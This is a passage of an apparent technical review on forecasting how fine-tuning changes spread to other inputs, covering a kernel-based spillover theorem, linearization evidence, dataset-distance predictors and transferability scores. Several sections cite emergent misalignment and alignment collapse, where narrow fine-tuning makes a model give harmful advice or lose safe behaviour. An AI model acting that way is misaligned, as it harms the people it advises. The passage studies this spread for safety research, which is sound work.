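To fit the training examples, the model has to change its outputs on them by R. Moving the parameters by one unit changes these outputs by at most about σ, so the parameters must move at least R/(2σ), where the 2 allows for curvature. Each step of gradient descent is a weighted sum of the gradients at the training examples, so nearly all of this movement stays inside the tangent space. A small part falls outside it because the gradients change as the parameters move. Inside the space, each unit of movement changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ, as a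 root mean square. Multiplying the two minimums gives the bound. The rest of the proof shows that the movement outside the space and the model's curvature are too small to cancel the effect, which requires R to be small compared with how quickly the gradients change.

In the last-layer example, suppose the model is trained on (1, 0) until an initial error of 1 disappears, then evaluated on a population split equally between (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The weights move by (1, 0), and the evaluation outputs change by 0.8 and 0. The average squared change is 0.32, and the spillover is half that, 0.16. Here γ² is also 0.32, R and σ are both 1, and the constant for a linear model is ½, so the bound is also exactly 0.16.

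### Why small parameter movements don't help

Developers often try to limit side effects by keeping the parameters close to their starting values, using small learning rates, early stopping, or a penalty for moving away. The theorem does not support using these methods to contain a change that the model still learns in full, because its proof already assumes that the parameters move only a little.

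Suppose every activation in the example were 100 times longer. Raising the output at (100, 0) by 1 would then take a weight change of 0.01, which is 100 times smaller than before, but the output at (80, 60) would still rise by 0.8. In the bound, γ and σ both grow by a factor of 100 and cancel.

A penalty can reduce spillover by preventing the model from fully fitting the training examples, but this also weakens the intended change. In simulations with a small attention model, Awasthi and colleagues found that a penalty substantially reduced parameter movement, but large overlap still produced large spillover. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* likewise reports that models whose parameters had moved similar distances could differ widely in how well they kept their broader abilities.

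### Simulations in which distant data changed more

Awasthi and colleagues tested their explanation on artificial data. Each input was a sequence of five tokens, and each token was a list of 80 random numbers. They first trained a model on 5,000 inputs from two populations, A and B, using a randomly generated network to produce the correct outputs. Then they altered the correct outputs for a small sample from A, fine-tuned the model on that sample for 50 steps, and measured how much its outputs changed on 1,000 inputs from B. They repeated each condition 40 times and used several models, including a linear one and one with a single attention layer (which combines information across tokens).

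In one set of simulations, the tokens of each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces had between none and all of their six directions in common. With 32 fine-tuning examples, average spillover rose with the number of shared directions:

| Model | No shared directions | All six shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| Attention | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

The other set tested distance directly. Both populations were Gaussian and centred on zero, but B had up to 80 times the variance of A (64 times, according to the appendix). The average squared distance between a token from A and one from B is 1 + c, where c is the ratio of the variances, so the typical distance grows from about 1.4 at c = 1 to 9 at c = 80. Spillover rose with c in both models, whereas it should have fallen if nearby data changed most.

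The kernel explains why in the linear model. Scaling an input scales its change in output by the same factor, so 80 times the variance means 80 times the spillover from any given update. The inputs in B are longer, which makes them farther away and also makes their outputs change more.

These results are evidence against Euclidean distance as a predictor, and cosine distance doesn't predict them either. Raising the variance of a Gaussian centred on zero scales up every input without changing its direction, so the angles between A and B, and therefore the cosine distances, stay the same while the spillover grows.

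Average cosine distance would also miss the effect of shared directions. In both populations an input x is exactly as likely as its opposite, −x, so the cosines between A and B average zero however many directions the subspaces share. For single tokens, ignoring the small noise that the simulation adds, the average squared cosine does change, rising from 0 with no shared directions to 1/6 with all six. The cancellation in the plain average is partly an artefact of centred data, and it cannot occur when the cosines between activations are all above 0.95. It may still affect researchers who subtract the average activation before measuring angles.

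The simulations measured distance between inputs. In the linear model the input serves as the representation, but the attention model computes internal activations, and Awasthi and colleagues did not report distances between those. Their results therefore do not show whether distances between the activations would have predicted the attention model's spillover.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem assumes a squared loss and gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with a log loss and the Adam optimizer. The simulations used Adam, but on models far smaller than any language model. Awasthi and colleagues offer their theorem as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment and call for more detailed tests on real language models.

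The bound can also weaken as the training set grows. New examples can add directions to the tangent space, and γ depends on the direction that changes the evaluation outputs least, so extra examples can never raise γ. If all evaluation inputs have activation (0.8, 0.6), training on (1, 0) alone gives γ = 0.8. Adding a training example at (0, 1) brings the direction (0.6, −0.8) into the tangent space. This direction has no effect on the output at (0.8, 0.6), so γ drops to zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Yet if both examples have an error of 1, the output at (0.8, 0.6) changes by 1.4, compared with 0.8 after training on (1, 0) alone.

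Emergent misalignment experiments fall well within this range. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the 6,000 answers in the insecure-code experiment could span up to 600 million directions even if each answer were one token long. Some of those directions almost certainly have almost no effect on how the model answers questions about ruling the world.

Like the central lemma of domain adaptation, the theorem can guarantee spread but not containment, even when the overlap is low.

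### Is fine-tuning close to linear?

Both the kernel argument and the theorem rely on a linear approximation around the starting model. If the gradients stayed fixed throughout training, the outputs would depend linearly on the parameters, and the final change at any prompt x′ would be a weighted sum of the kernel values between x′ and the training examples. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training.

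Even in this regime, the result of full training can differ considerably from that of the first step. Suppose the training set teaches a change of 1 at (1, 0) and also contains an example at (0.8, 0.6) whose output should stay the same. The first step moves the weights along (1, 0), which also changes the output of the second example. Later steps correct this, and by the end of training the weights have moved by (1, −1.33). The output at (0, 1) therefore falls by 1.33, although its kernel with (1, 0) is zero. Examples that teach a model where not to show a behaviour can thus affect prompts whose outputs the first step does not change.

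The first-order prediction is well established for single steps. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) compared it with the exact change in loss after one step, at several points during fine-tuning, and found a squared correlation of about 1.

Evidence on whole training runs is mixed. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested 14 language tasks and often found kernel behaviour when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that the linear approximation fails in some of those cases. They propose penalising movement away from the original parameters to keep the approximation accurate, and prove a limit on how far the fine-tuned model can then drift from it.

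Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also measured that drift in RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model, fine-tuned with LoRA (a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged). The table gives the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its linear approximation.

| Strength of penalty | Grammar task: divergence | Grammar task: accuracy | Sentiment task: divergence | Sentiment task: accuracy |
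|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 79.7% | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 80.2% | 0.55 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 79.6% | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.11 | 74.6% | 0.32 | 89.3% |

A strong penalty brings the two models closer, and up to a strength of 10 it reduces accuracy only slightly. But the remaining gap isn't small. For a single yes-or-no answer, a divergence of 0.54 is about the difference between a model that gives "yes" a probability of 95% and one that gives it 48%. The title claims more than these figures support, at least for ordinary fine-tuning without a penalty.

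Results from larger models are more favourable to the first-order approximation, though they cover only small changes to the weights. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) tested the approximation on six language models, for changes 0.05% to 0.25% the size of the original weights. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measured its error on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters and defends its use on that basis.

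Larger learning rates make local approximations worse. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used the gradient, the curvature and the actual parameter change to predict how much fine-tuning would damage a model's performance on its original training data. The predictions were close at small learning rates but increasingly overestimated the damage at larger ones. Someone forecasting before training would not know the parameter change.

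There is little theoretical reason to expect scale to solve this. In classical results, very wide networks approach the kernel regime, but *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) found that attention moved further from it as width increased.

Curvature can also lead training to change behaviours that the first step barely affects. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider a model whose safe behaviour depends on a small set of parameter directions, and a harmless task whose initial gradient is almost perpendicular to all of them. The kernel therefore predicts almost no effect on safety. They prove that if curvature bends the training path towards those directions, movement along them grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the loss of safety at least as fast as the fourth power. Doubling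 the length of a short training run would then multiply the lower bound on this loss by 16. The result applies early in training and depends on the assumed curvature, but it shows how first-order forecasts can miss a loss of safety.

To rank prompts, we need only assume that those most affected at the start remain the most affected later, which is a weaker assumption than a fixed kernel. Ren makes this assumption and tests it on handwritten digits. The kernel's overall size changed a great deal during training, but after about the first 30 of 1,000 passes through the data, the ranking of other digits by how strongly they responded to a given digit was fairly stable.

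*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses the same framework to suggest why a fine-tuned language model sometimes answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland also confirmed that the relative influence of a training example on other inputs stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. Where that holds, a kernel measured before training could still correctly rank prompts by how much they will have changed by the end, even if its estimates of the size of each change were badly wrong. A distance between activations could do the same only to the extent that it agrees with the kernel.

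## Distance between datasets as a predictor of lost accuracy

Researchers have studied distance as a predictor for longest in models that stay fixed. They train a classifier, leave it unchanged, and test whether the distance from its training data to a new dataset predicts how much accuracy it will lose on the new data. Such predictions would be useful because labels are expensive. For example, a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere would like to know how well it works on local patients before paying doctors to check thousands of images.

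The usual method is to take several labelled datasets, measure the distance to each and the accuracy lost on each, and fit a line to the results. If a model loses 5 points of accuracy on a dataset at distance 0.2 and 10 points on one at distance 0.4, the line predicts a loss of 7.5 points on an unlabelled dataset at distance 0.3. The prediction therefore depends on the datasets used to fit the line as well as on the distance.

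### Five measures of distance

- Proxy A-distance: 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate of a domain classifier. This is Ben-David and colleagues' estimate of the half-divergence, and some researchers double it.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD): |mean of φ(a) over the source − mean of φ(b) over the target|, where a and b are activations and φ is a transformation that the researcher chooses by picking a kernel. If φ leaves the activations as they are, MMD is the Euclidean distance between the centroids.
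- Fréchet distance: |μ_S − μ_T|² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½). Here μ is a centroid, Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how widely the activations scatter in each direction, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence: ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where P and Q are the word frequencies in the two datasets and M is their average. It requires no model.
- Optimal transport (Wasserstein) distance: the smallest possible total of γ(a, b) × |a − b|, where γ is a plan for moving the source activations onto the target ones.

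Suppose each activation is a single number, and the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the target has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the simplest form of MMD is zero because the means are equal, while the Fréchet distance is 1 + 9 − 6 = 4. A target with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 also has a Fréchet distance of 4. The Fréchet distance therefore doesn't show whether the data moved or spread out, and a classifier may cope with one change much better than the other.

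### Predicting errors on text

Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, collected reviews from 23 domains, including 21 Amazon product categories. They trained a sentiment classifier on each domain and tested it on the other 22, which gave 506 pairs. They also trained part-of-speech taggers in 8 domains. They calculated the proxy A-distance from the text itself and, separately, from the last-layer activations of the model being tested. They compared these distances with another predictor, the fall in the model's average confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its predicted answer.

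The table shows how far the predictions missed the actual loss, in percentage points on average.

| Predictor | Sentiment | Sentiment with tags added | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average loss | 5.20 | 4.35 | 1.06 |
| Proxy A-distance, from text | 2.51 | 4.35 | 1.24 |
| Proxy A-distance, from activations | 2.15 | 4.60 | 0.89 |
| Fall in confidence | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.89 |

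On ordinary reviews, distance between activations was the best predictor, with less than half the error of guessing the average loss in accuracy. In the tagging task, the losses varied little, so no predictor could improve much on guessing the average, and the text-based distance did worse than that.

For the middle column, Elsahar and Gallé put one meaningless tag in front of every source review and a different one in front of every target review. This made the datasets trivial to tell apart without adding any information about sentiment. The text-based distance rose to its maximum of 1 for every pair, so a line fitted to it could only predict the average loss of accuracy. The activation-based distance also failed, mainly in shallow models. In models with five layers it still varied between pairs, perhaps because training had made the upper layers insensitive to the tag.

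Kashyap and colleagues compared more measures using DistilBERT, a small language model, and averaged its final-layer activations for each text. These are some of their correlations with the loss of accuracy:

| Measure | Parts of speech | Names of people, places etc. | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Jensen-Shannon, over words | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
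| Optimal transport | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Even the correlation of 0.71 leaves half the variation in lost accuracy unexplained. Word counts predicted the loss about as well as any measure computed from the model's activations. The better kernel for MMD changed with the task, and a researcher without labels would not know which to pick.

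Cosine distance was nearly useless on two of the three tasks, and Kashyap and colleagues call it unreliable despite its popularity. This is a reason for caution about the emergent misalignment work, which relies on cosine distance, but it doesn't test that work directly, because Kashyap and colleagues computed the distance from individual texts, whereas Li and colleagues measure it from the centroid of the training prompts. Kashyap and colleagues also found that their datasets overlapped heavily, with many texts lying closer to another dataset than to their own, so a single distance between two such datasets doesn't describe either very well.

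### Artificial and natural changes in images

Distance predicts accuracy very well on image datasets made by altering existing ones. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) created thousands of labelled datasets by replacing the backgrounds of images and then rotating, shifting or recolouring them. The Spearman correlation between Fréchet distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both handwritten digits and photographs.

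They then fitted a line to the altered datasets and applied it to five real datasets. They also trained a small neural network to predict accuracy from the distance, the centroid and a summary of the covariances.

| Real dataset | Actual accuracy (%) | Predicted from distance | Predicted by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
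| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |

Distance predicted exactly the wrong order of accuracy for the three photograph datasets, although with only three this could easily be chance. Distance can mislead in cases like Caltech, whose pictures have plain backgrounds that make them very different from the cluttered training photographs but also easier to classify. The network predicted accuracy better there because it had information about how the data differed as well as by how much.

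A follow-up, *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021), used richer descriptions of each dataset and found the same gap between altered and real data. Its typical error in predicting accuracy was as low as 1.28 points on artificially corrupted images, but always above 7 on real ones.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, 2021) tested this gap on 12 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They divided the changes into artificial corruptions (such as noise, fog and blur), natural changes (such as new photographs, video frames and sketches), and an adversarial set of real photographs collected to fool classifiers. For each classifier, they fitted a line on one group and used it to predict accuracy on another.

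Their own method, difference of confidences, is also simple. If a classifier's average confidence is 80% on familiar data and 60% on sketches, the difference is 20 points. Subtracting that from an accuracy of 76% on familiar data gives an estimate of 56% on sketches, which is then adjusted using a fitted line. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Predictor | Corruptions, line from other corruptions | Corruptions, line from natural changes | Natural changes, line from corruptions | Adversarial set, line from corruptions |
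|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no loss | 32.8 | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Proxy A-distance | 5.2 | 13.4 | 33.5 | 110.9 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 4.5 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 9.6 | 5.0 | 38.8 |

All the distances predicted lost accuracy well when fitted on one set of corruptions and tested on another. On natural changes, they did worse than using the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy, and that estimate was off by about 9 points. The proxy A-distance did worse than assuming no loss, and on the adversarial set its average error exceeded 100 points, so some of its predicted accuracies must have fallen outside the range from 0 to 100%.

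Yet the proxy A-distance correlated quite well with the accuracy lost on natural changes, better than MMD or Fréchet distance did. Its predictions were wrong because the line used to convert distance into lost accuracy had been fitted to corruptions. MMD and Fréchet distance looked uninformative when Guillory and colleagues pooled all the classifiers, but much more informative within a single one. Anyone who reports only a pooled correlation could therefore choose the wrong measure.

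Confidence was not always the best predictor. Fréchet distance was better, by a factor of two in the table, when natural changes were used to predict the accuracy lost under corruptions. No method came near a usable estimate on the adversarial photographs, where classifiers were often confidently wrong.

### Changes in the mix of labels

Distances also depend on how common each answer is, even if the inputs for each answer look the same as before. Suppose a classifier's activations are 0 for every cat and 10 for every dog, and it classifies 99% of cats and 91% of dogs correctly. The training data are half cats and half dogs, so their centroid is 5 and accuracy is 95%. A new dataset with 90% cats has a centroid of 1, and one with 90% dogs has a centroid of 9. Both are at distance 4 from the training data, but accuracy rises to 98.2% on the first and falls to 91.8% on the second.

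Accuracy estimates based on confidence can be unreliable here too. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes tests on datasets that contain only the two rarest classes. On one cardiac imaging task, the estimate from difference of confidences was off by 14.4 points, or 5.1 points when the adjustment was made separately for each class. A method that counts the share of answers above a confidence threshold was off by 3.2 points without separate adjustments.

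Differences in the mix of labels do not always explain lost accuracy. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), changes in answer types explained little of the models' drop in performance on new text.

### Retests since 2025

Recent work has focused on the model's outputs and includes few clean tests of dataset distance on modern language models. The closest to such a test is by Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* They tried to rank 15 cities by how accurately classifiers detected offensive tweets, and 15 Amazon categories by how accurately they classified sentiment. The classifiers included RoBERTa and Llama-3.1-8B. Language models asked to predict the classifier's mistakes gave more reliable rankings than a "semantic drift" measure.

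This is weak evidence against distance, however, because their drift measure does not compare datasets. It is the predicted label's highest textual similarity to any of the possible labels. A predicted label is normally one of the possible labels, so its similarity is 1 whether or not the prediction is right. A more useful result is that rankings became more reliable as the differences in accuracy between domains grew. A high rank correlation may therefore depend as much on the choice of domains as on the predictor.

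*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) found that the optimal transport distance between activations correlated strongly with accuracy in both vision and language models, but the two sets of activations came from the same dataset. The result is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show whether the distance predicts accuracy in a new domain.

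The geometry of a test set's activations can help predict accuracy without the training data. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) sorted questions into groups with different shares of correct answers from a Llama model, and measured how far apart each group's activations lay. In one test of the 8-billion-parameter model, this dispersion rose from 0.076 in groups with 30% correct answers to 0.089 in groups with 100%.

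Fitted conversions can still fail on new data in language models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a way of correcting a model's confidence using its token probabilities. The correction worked well on data like those used to fit it, but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another.

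### From lost accuracy to spread

All these studies predict mistakes, but a model may perform an unwanted behaviour competently. For example, a model that gives harmful medical advice fluently, relevantly and confidently may still pass a medical exam, so a distance that predicts exam scores does not necessarily predict whether the model will give harmful advice.

Confidence predicted lost accuracy better than distance did on most natural changes, but it is of little use for forecasting spread before training. It is calculated from the fine-tuned model's outputs, which don't exist until after training, when the developer can test the model directly. Distance therefore has fewer competing predictors when forecasting spread than when forecasting errors.

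The experiment with tags also suggests that the best layer for predicting errors may be a poor one for predicting spread. A good sentiment classifier should ignore a meaningless tag, and so should a measure that predicts its accuracy. But fine-tuning can tie a behaviour to such a tag, for instance to a particular system prompt, so that the behaviour rarely appears without it. A layer that has discarded the tag would then give a misleadingly small distance between inputs with and without it.

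Fitted lines probably have the same problem here. A line relating distance to elicitation rates, fitted on artificial variations of a prompt, may not hold for real users' questions, so researchers should test it on a kind of change that was not used in the fitting.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned 10 language models to predict whether they would answer a multiple-choice question correctly, and studied how this ability changed with distance from the training data. On topics held out from training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 when they asked the original models. They measured the distance from each question to its 100 nearest training questions, which avoids the problem of a centroid that falls between topics, though they used a separate text model.

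The models' predictions tracked their real accuracy near the training data, but farther away they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one option, right or wrong. When a model was trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. For arithmetic, where the held-out topics were closer to the training ones, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.99. The models learned to judge consistency early in training, and this ability spread to other datasets. They learned to judge accuracy later, and that ability did not spread far from the training data. Because the same fine-tuning taught two abilities that spread over different distances, a single curve relating distance to spread would have been wrong for at least one of them.

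## Scores for choosing a pre-trained model, and how stable they are

A hospital that wants to detect pneumonia in X-rays can start from any of hundreds of published image models. To rank them with a transferability score, it runs its labelled X-rays through each model once, without training, and uses a formula to turn the resulting predictions or activations into a number. Unlike the distances in the previous section, this score is meant to predict the result of training, so a higher number should mean higher accuracy after fine-tuning.

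To test a score, researchers fine-tune every candidate model. Many then compare the scores with the final accuracies using a weighted Kendall correlation, which gives more weight to pairs that include the best models. With 11 candidates and the usual weights, the pair of the two best models counts about eight times as much as the pair of the two worst.

### LEEP in three steps

LEEP (log expected empirical prediction) works for models that already classify something. It measures how well a model's old labels predict the new ones (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020, *LEEP*). Suppose a candidate model tells cats from dogs, and a developer with four labelled photographs wants to tell lynxes from wolves.

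| Photograph | New label | Model's probability of cat | Model's probability of dog | Combined probability of the new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lynx | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | lynx | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | wolf | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 4 | wolf | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

1. Run each target input x through the model and record θ(x, z), the probability it gives to each old label z. These are the cat and dog columns.
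2. Estimate P(y | z), how often each new label y goes with each old label z. The four photographs have a total cat probability of 2.0, of which 1.6 comes from lynxes, so P(lynx | cat) = 0.8. In the same way, P(wolf | dog) = 0.8.
3. Combine the two to get a probability for each photograph's correct new label, then average the logarithms:

LEEP = average over the target examples of log [sum over z of P(y | z) × θ(x, z)]

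For the first photograph, the sum is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The average of the four logarithms is −0.39. A perfect score is 0, and a model that gave every photograph a 50% chance of being a cat would score −0.69.

The names of the old labels do not affect the LEEP score. If the model labelled lynxes as dogs and wolves as cats with the same probabilities, the score would still be −0.39.

NCE (negative conditional entropy) is an older score that keeps only the most likely old label for each input. In this example it is 0, the best possible value, because "cat" always goes with lynx and "dog" with wolf. A variant called NLEEP replaces the old labels with clusters of activations, so it also works for models without a classifier.

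### Scores computed from activations

LogME, from You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, measures how well a linear rule could predict the labels from the model's activations. Simply fitting the best rule would be misleading, because a rule with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels on a small dataset. LogME therefore averages over all possible weights:

LogME = (1/n) × the largest value, over all α and β, of log ∫ p(w | α) p(y | F, w, β) dw

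Here n is the number of target examples, F holds their activations, y their labels, and w the weights of the linear rule. The formula assumes that each weight has mean 0 and variance 1/α, and that the labels differ from the rule's predictions by random noise with variance 1/β. If each activation has D numbers, the logarithm of the integral equals

(n/2) log β + (D/2) log α − (n/2) log 2π − (β/2)|Fm − y|² − (α/2)|m|² − ½ log|A|

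where A = αI + βFᵀF and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀy, the most probable weights. The term with |Fm − y|² penalises errors, and the one with |m|² penalises large weights.

Suppose two examples have activations 1 and −1, and α and β are fixed at 1. If their labels are 1 and −1, a multiple of the activation fits them, and the log evidence per example is −1.36. If both labels are 1, no multiple of the activation fits them, and it falls to −1.69. For classification, LogME computes this value for each class separately, labelling members of the class 1 and all other examples 0, then averages the results.

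H-score, introduced in 2019, compares the variation between classes with the total variation:

H = Tr(Σ_f⁻¹ Σ_z)

Σ_f is the covariance matrix of the activations, and Σ_z is the covariance matrix after replacing each activation with its class mean. Suppose each activation is a single number, with values 1 and 3 in one class and 7 and 9 in the other. The total variance is 10, and the variance of the class means (2 and 8) is 9, so H is 0.9. *PACTran* (2022) points out that H-score is optimal only for a least-squares loss, which developers rarely use for classification. LogME also fits class labels as numbers.

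H-score is unreliable on small datasets. When activations have more dimensions than there are examples, a linear rule can usually separate any classes perfectly, so the formula gives every candidate the same value, the number of classes minus one. Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, found H-scores about 75 times too high on small samples of artificial data. They correct this by mixing Σ_f with a multiple of the identity matrix and scaling down Σ_z to match, which raised the score's correlation with accuracy by up to 0.8.

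Two other common scores are TransRate and the Gaussian Bhattacharyya coefficient (GBC). TransRate estimates how much information the activations carry about the labels by comparing their overall spread with their spread within each class. GBC fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's activations and measures how much the distributions overlap.

### Separability instead of distance

These scores use target labels to measure how well a model already separates the target classes, not the distance between domains. The model's original training data affect the score only through the model itself. Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, and their experiments suggest that the source matters too.

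One study adapted a classifier from each of five collections of chest X-rays to each of the others, giving 20 ordered pairs. Collections with well-separated classes were easier targets (separability had a correlation of 0.93 with performance) but worse sources (−0.92). The difference in separability between two collections correctly predicted which direction would work better for all 10 pairs of collections, although five collections is a very small sample.

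A distance could not have made that prediction, because the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A. For the same reason, if training on insecure code makes a model's medical advice harmful but training on bad medical advice leaves its code unaffected, no symmetric distance between the two sets of prompts can explain the difference.

### Early results and the number of classes

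The first papers made strong claims for these scores. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues reported correlations up to 30% better than the best rival's when they adapted a model from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. In tests on 22 models and 17 tasks, You and colleagues found LogME up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning, and they called it the first practical method. *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested TransRate on 32 models and 16 tasks and reported that it usually beat both earlier scores.

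These findings soon conflicted. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, note that NCE beat LEEP in the LogME paper but lost to it in two other papers. LogME beat LEEP in the paper that introduced LogME but lost to it in the paper that introduced GBC.

One reason is that in some tests a score could do well just by tracking the number of classes. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues built 200 target tasks by drawing between 2 and 100 classes from CIFAR-100, then checked whether LEEP predicted the accuracy on each. But tasks with more classes are usually harder, and LEEP falls as the number of classes rises. For a model whose outputs carry no information about the new labels, LEEP is −0.69 with two equally common classes and −4.6 with 100. Ibrahim and colleagues found that NCE and NLEEP also depend on the number of classes, and that all three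 scores are sensitive to differences in class size.

Agostinelli and colleagues repeated this kind of test on four datasets and added a baseline that ranks tasks only by number of classes. They then reran the tests with the same number of classes in every task. The table shows average weighted Kendall correlations.

| Score | Number of classes varies | Number of classes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GBC | 0.90 | 0.54 |
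| NLEEP | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| LEEP | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Number of classes | 0.87 | not applicable |
| H-score | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| LogME | −0.78 | 0.46 |

Counting the classes in each task worked almost as well as the best scores. With the same model and formula, LogME went from strongly misleading to moderately useful when the tasks had equal numbers of classes.

### The pool of candidate models

Huang and colleagues' own results show how much a score's success depends on the candidates. In one set of experiments they ranked seven network architectures, all trained on ImageNet. In another, they ranked copies of a single architecture trained on 11 different datasets. The targets included CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. These are the Pearson correlations with accuracy after fine-tuning:

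| Score | CIFAR-100, seven architectures | Fashion-MNIST, seven architectures | CIFAR-100, 11 source datasets | Fashion-MNIST, 11 source datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEEP | 0.97 | −0.49 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| NCE | 0.97 | −0.56 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| H-score | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| LogME | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| TransRate | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

LEEP was nearly perfect for choosing an architecture for CIFAR-100 (correlation 0.97), but for Fashion-MNIST it tended to favour the worse architectures (−0.49). With the other pool of models, it did better on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-100. Because the correlations come from only seven models, a rough 95% interval around −0.49 runs from −0.91 to 0.42. Even the upper end is far below 0.97, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two datasets.

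A pool of models can also make the task too easy. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined a benchmark of 11 image models that many papers use. Most of the models belong to two families and come in several sizes, and the largest nearly always win. A fixed ranking based mainly on size, the same for every dataset, achieved an average weighted Kendall correlation of 0.91. Among the scores, LogME did best at 0.57, while TransRate reached 0.20 and GBC 0.01. The fixed ranking had some advantage because they designed it after seeing which models tended to win. Even so, a ranking that ignores the target data shouldn't win a test of how well scores match models to that data. When they kept only one model per family, every score's correlation fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets.

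Language models have the same problem. RoBERTa came first in all six of the LogME paper's language tasks, so always choosing it would have picked the best model every time.

In *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition*, Singh, Li and Al Khalil (2025) tested three scores on the task of recognising the current stage of an operation from video frames. They ranked 15 candidate models for one type of operation and 12 for the other. LogME's weighted Kendall correlation was about 0.83 for both, while TransRate's was about −0.19, so TransRate tended to rank better models lower.

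LogME's high correlations depended on a few models. On the first dataset, its correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.24 without the top three models, and to −0.07 without the weakest three as well. On the second, removing the best model cut it from 0.83 to 0.36. The score separated very good models from very bad ones but could not rank those in between, where a developer most needs help.

The scores have done well where the candidates differ in simple ways. In *Assessing the Value of Transfer Learning Metrics for RF Domain Adaptation*, Wong, McPherson and Michaels (2022) trained networks to recognise 23 types of radio signal. The networks shared an architecture, and their training data differed only in noise level, frequency offset, or both. LEEP and LogME correlated strongly with accuracy after transfer, and the team could use them to predict a range for that accuracy. These controlled changes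 in the training data resemble the artificial image corruptions on which distances also predicted accuracy well.

### The target data and the measure of success

Agostinelli and colleagues compared five scores across about 715,000 experimental setups. Each setup combined a pool of source models, a target dataset and one of four ways to measure success. The tasks were image segmentation (labelling every pixel) and image classification. Many setups share the same fine-tuned models, so they are far from independent. The table shows how often each score came first.

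| Score | Segmentation: share of wins | Classification: share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| LogME | 56% | 17% |
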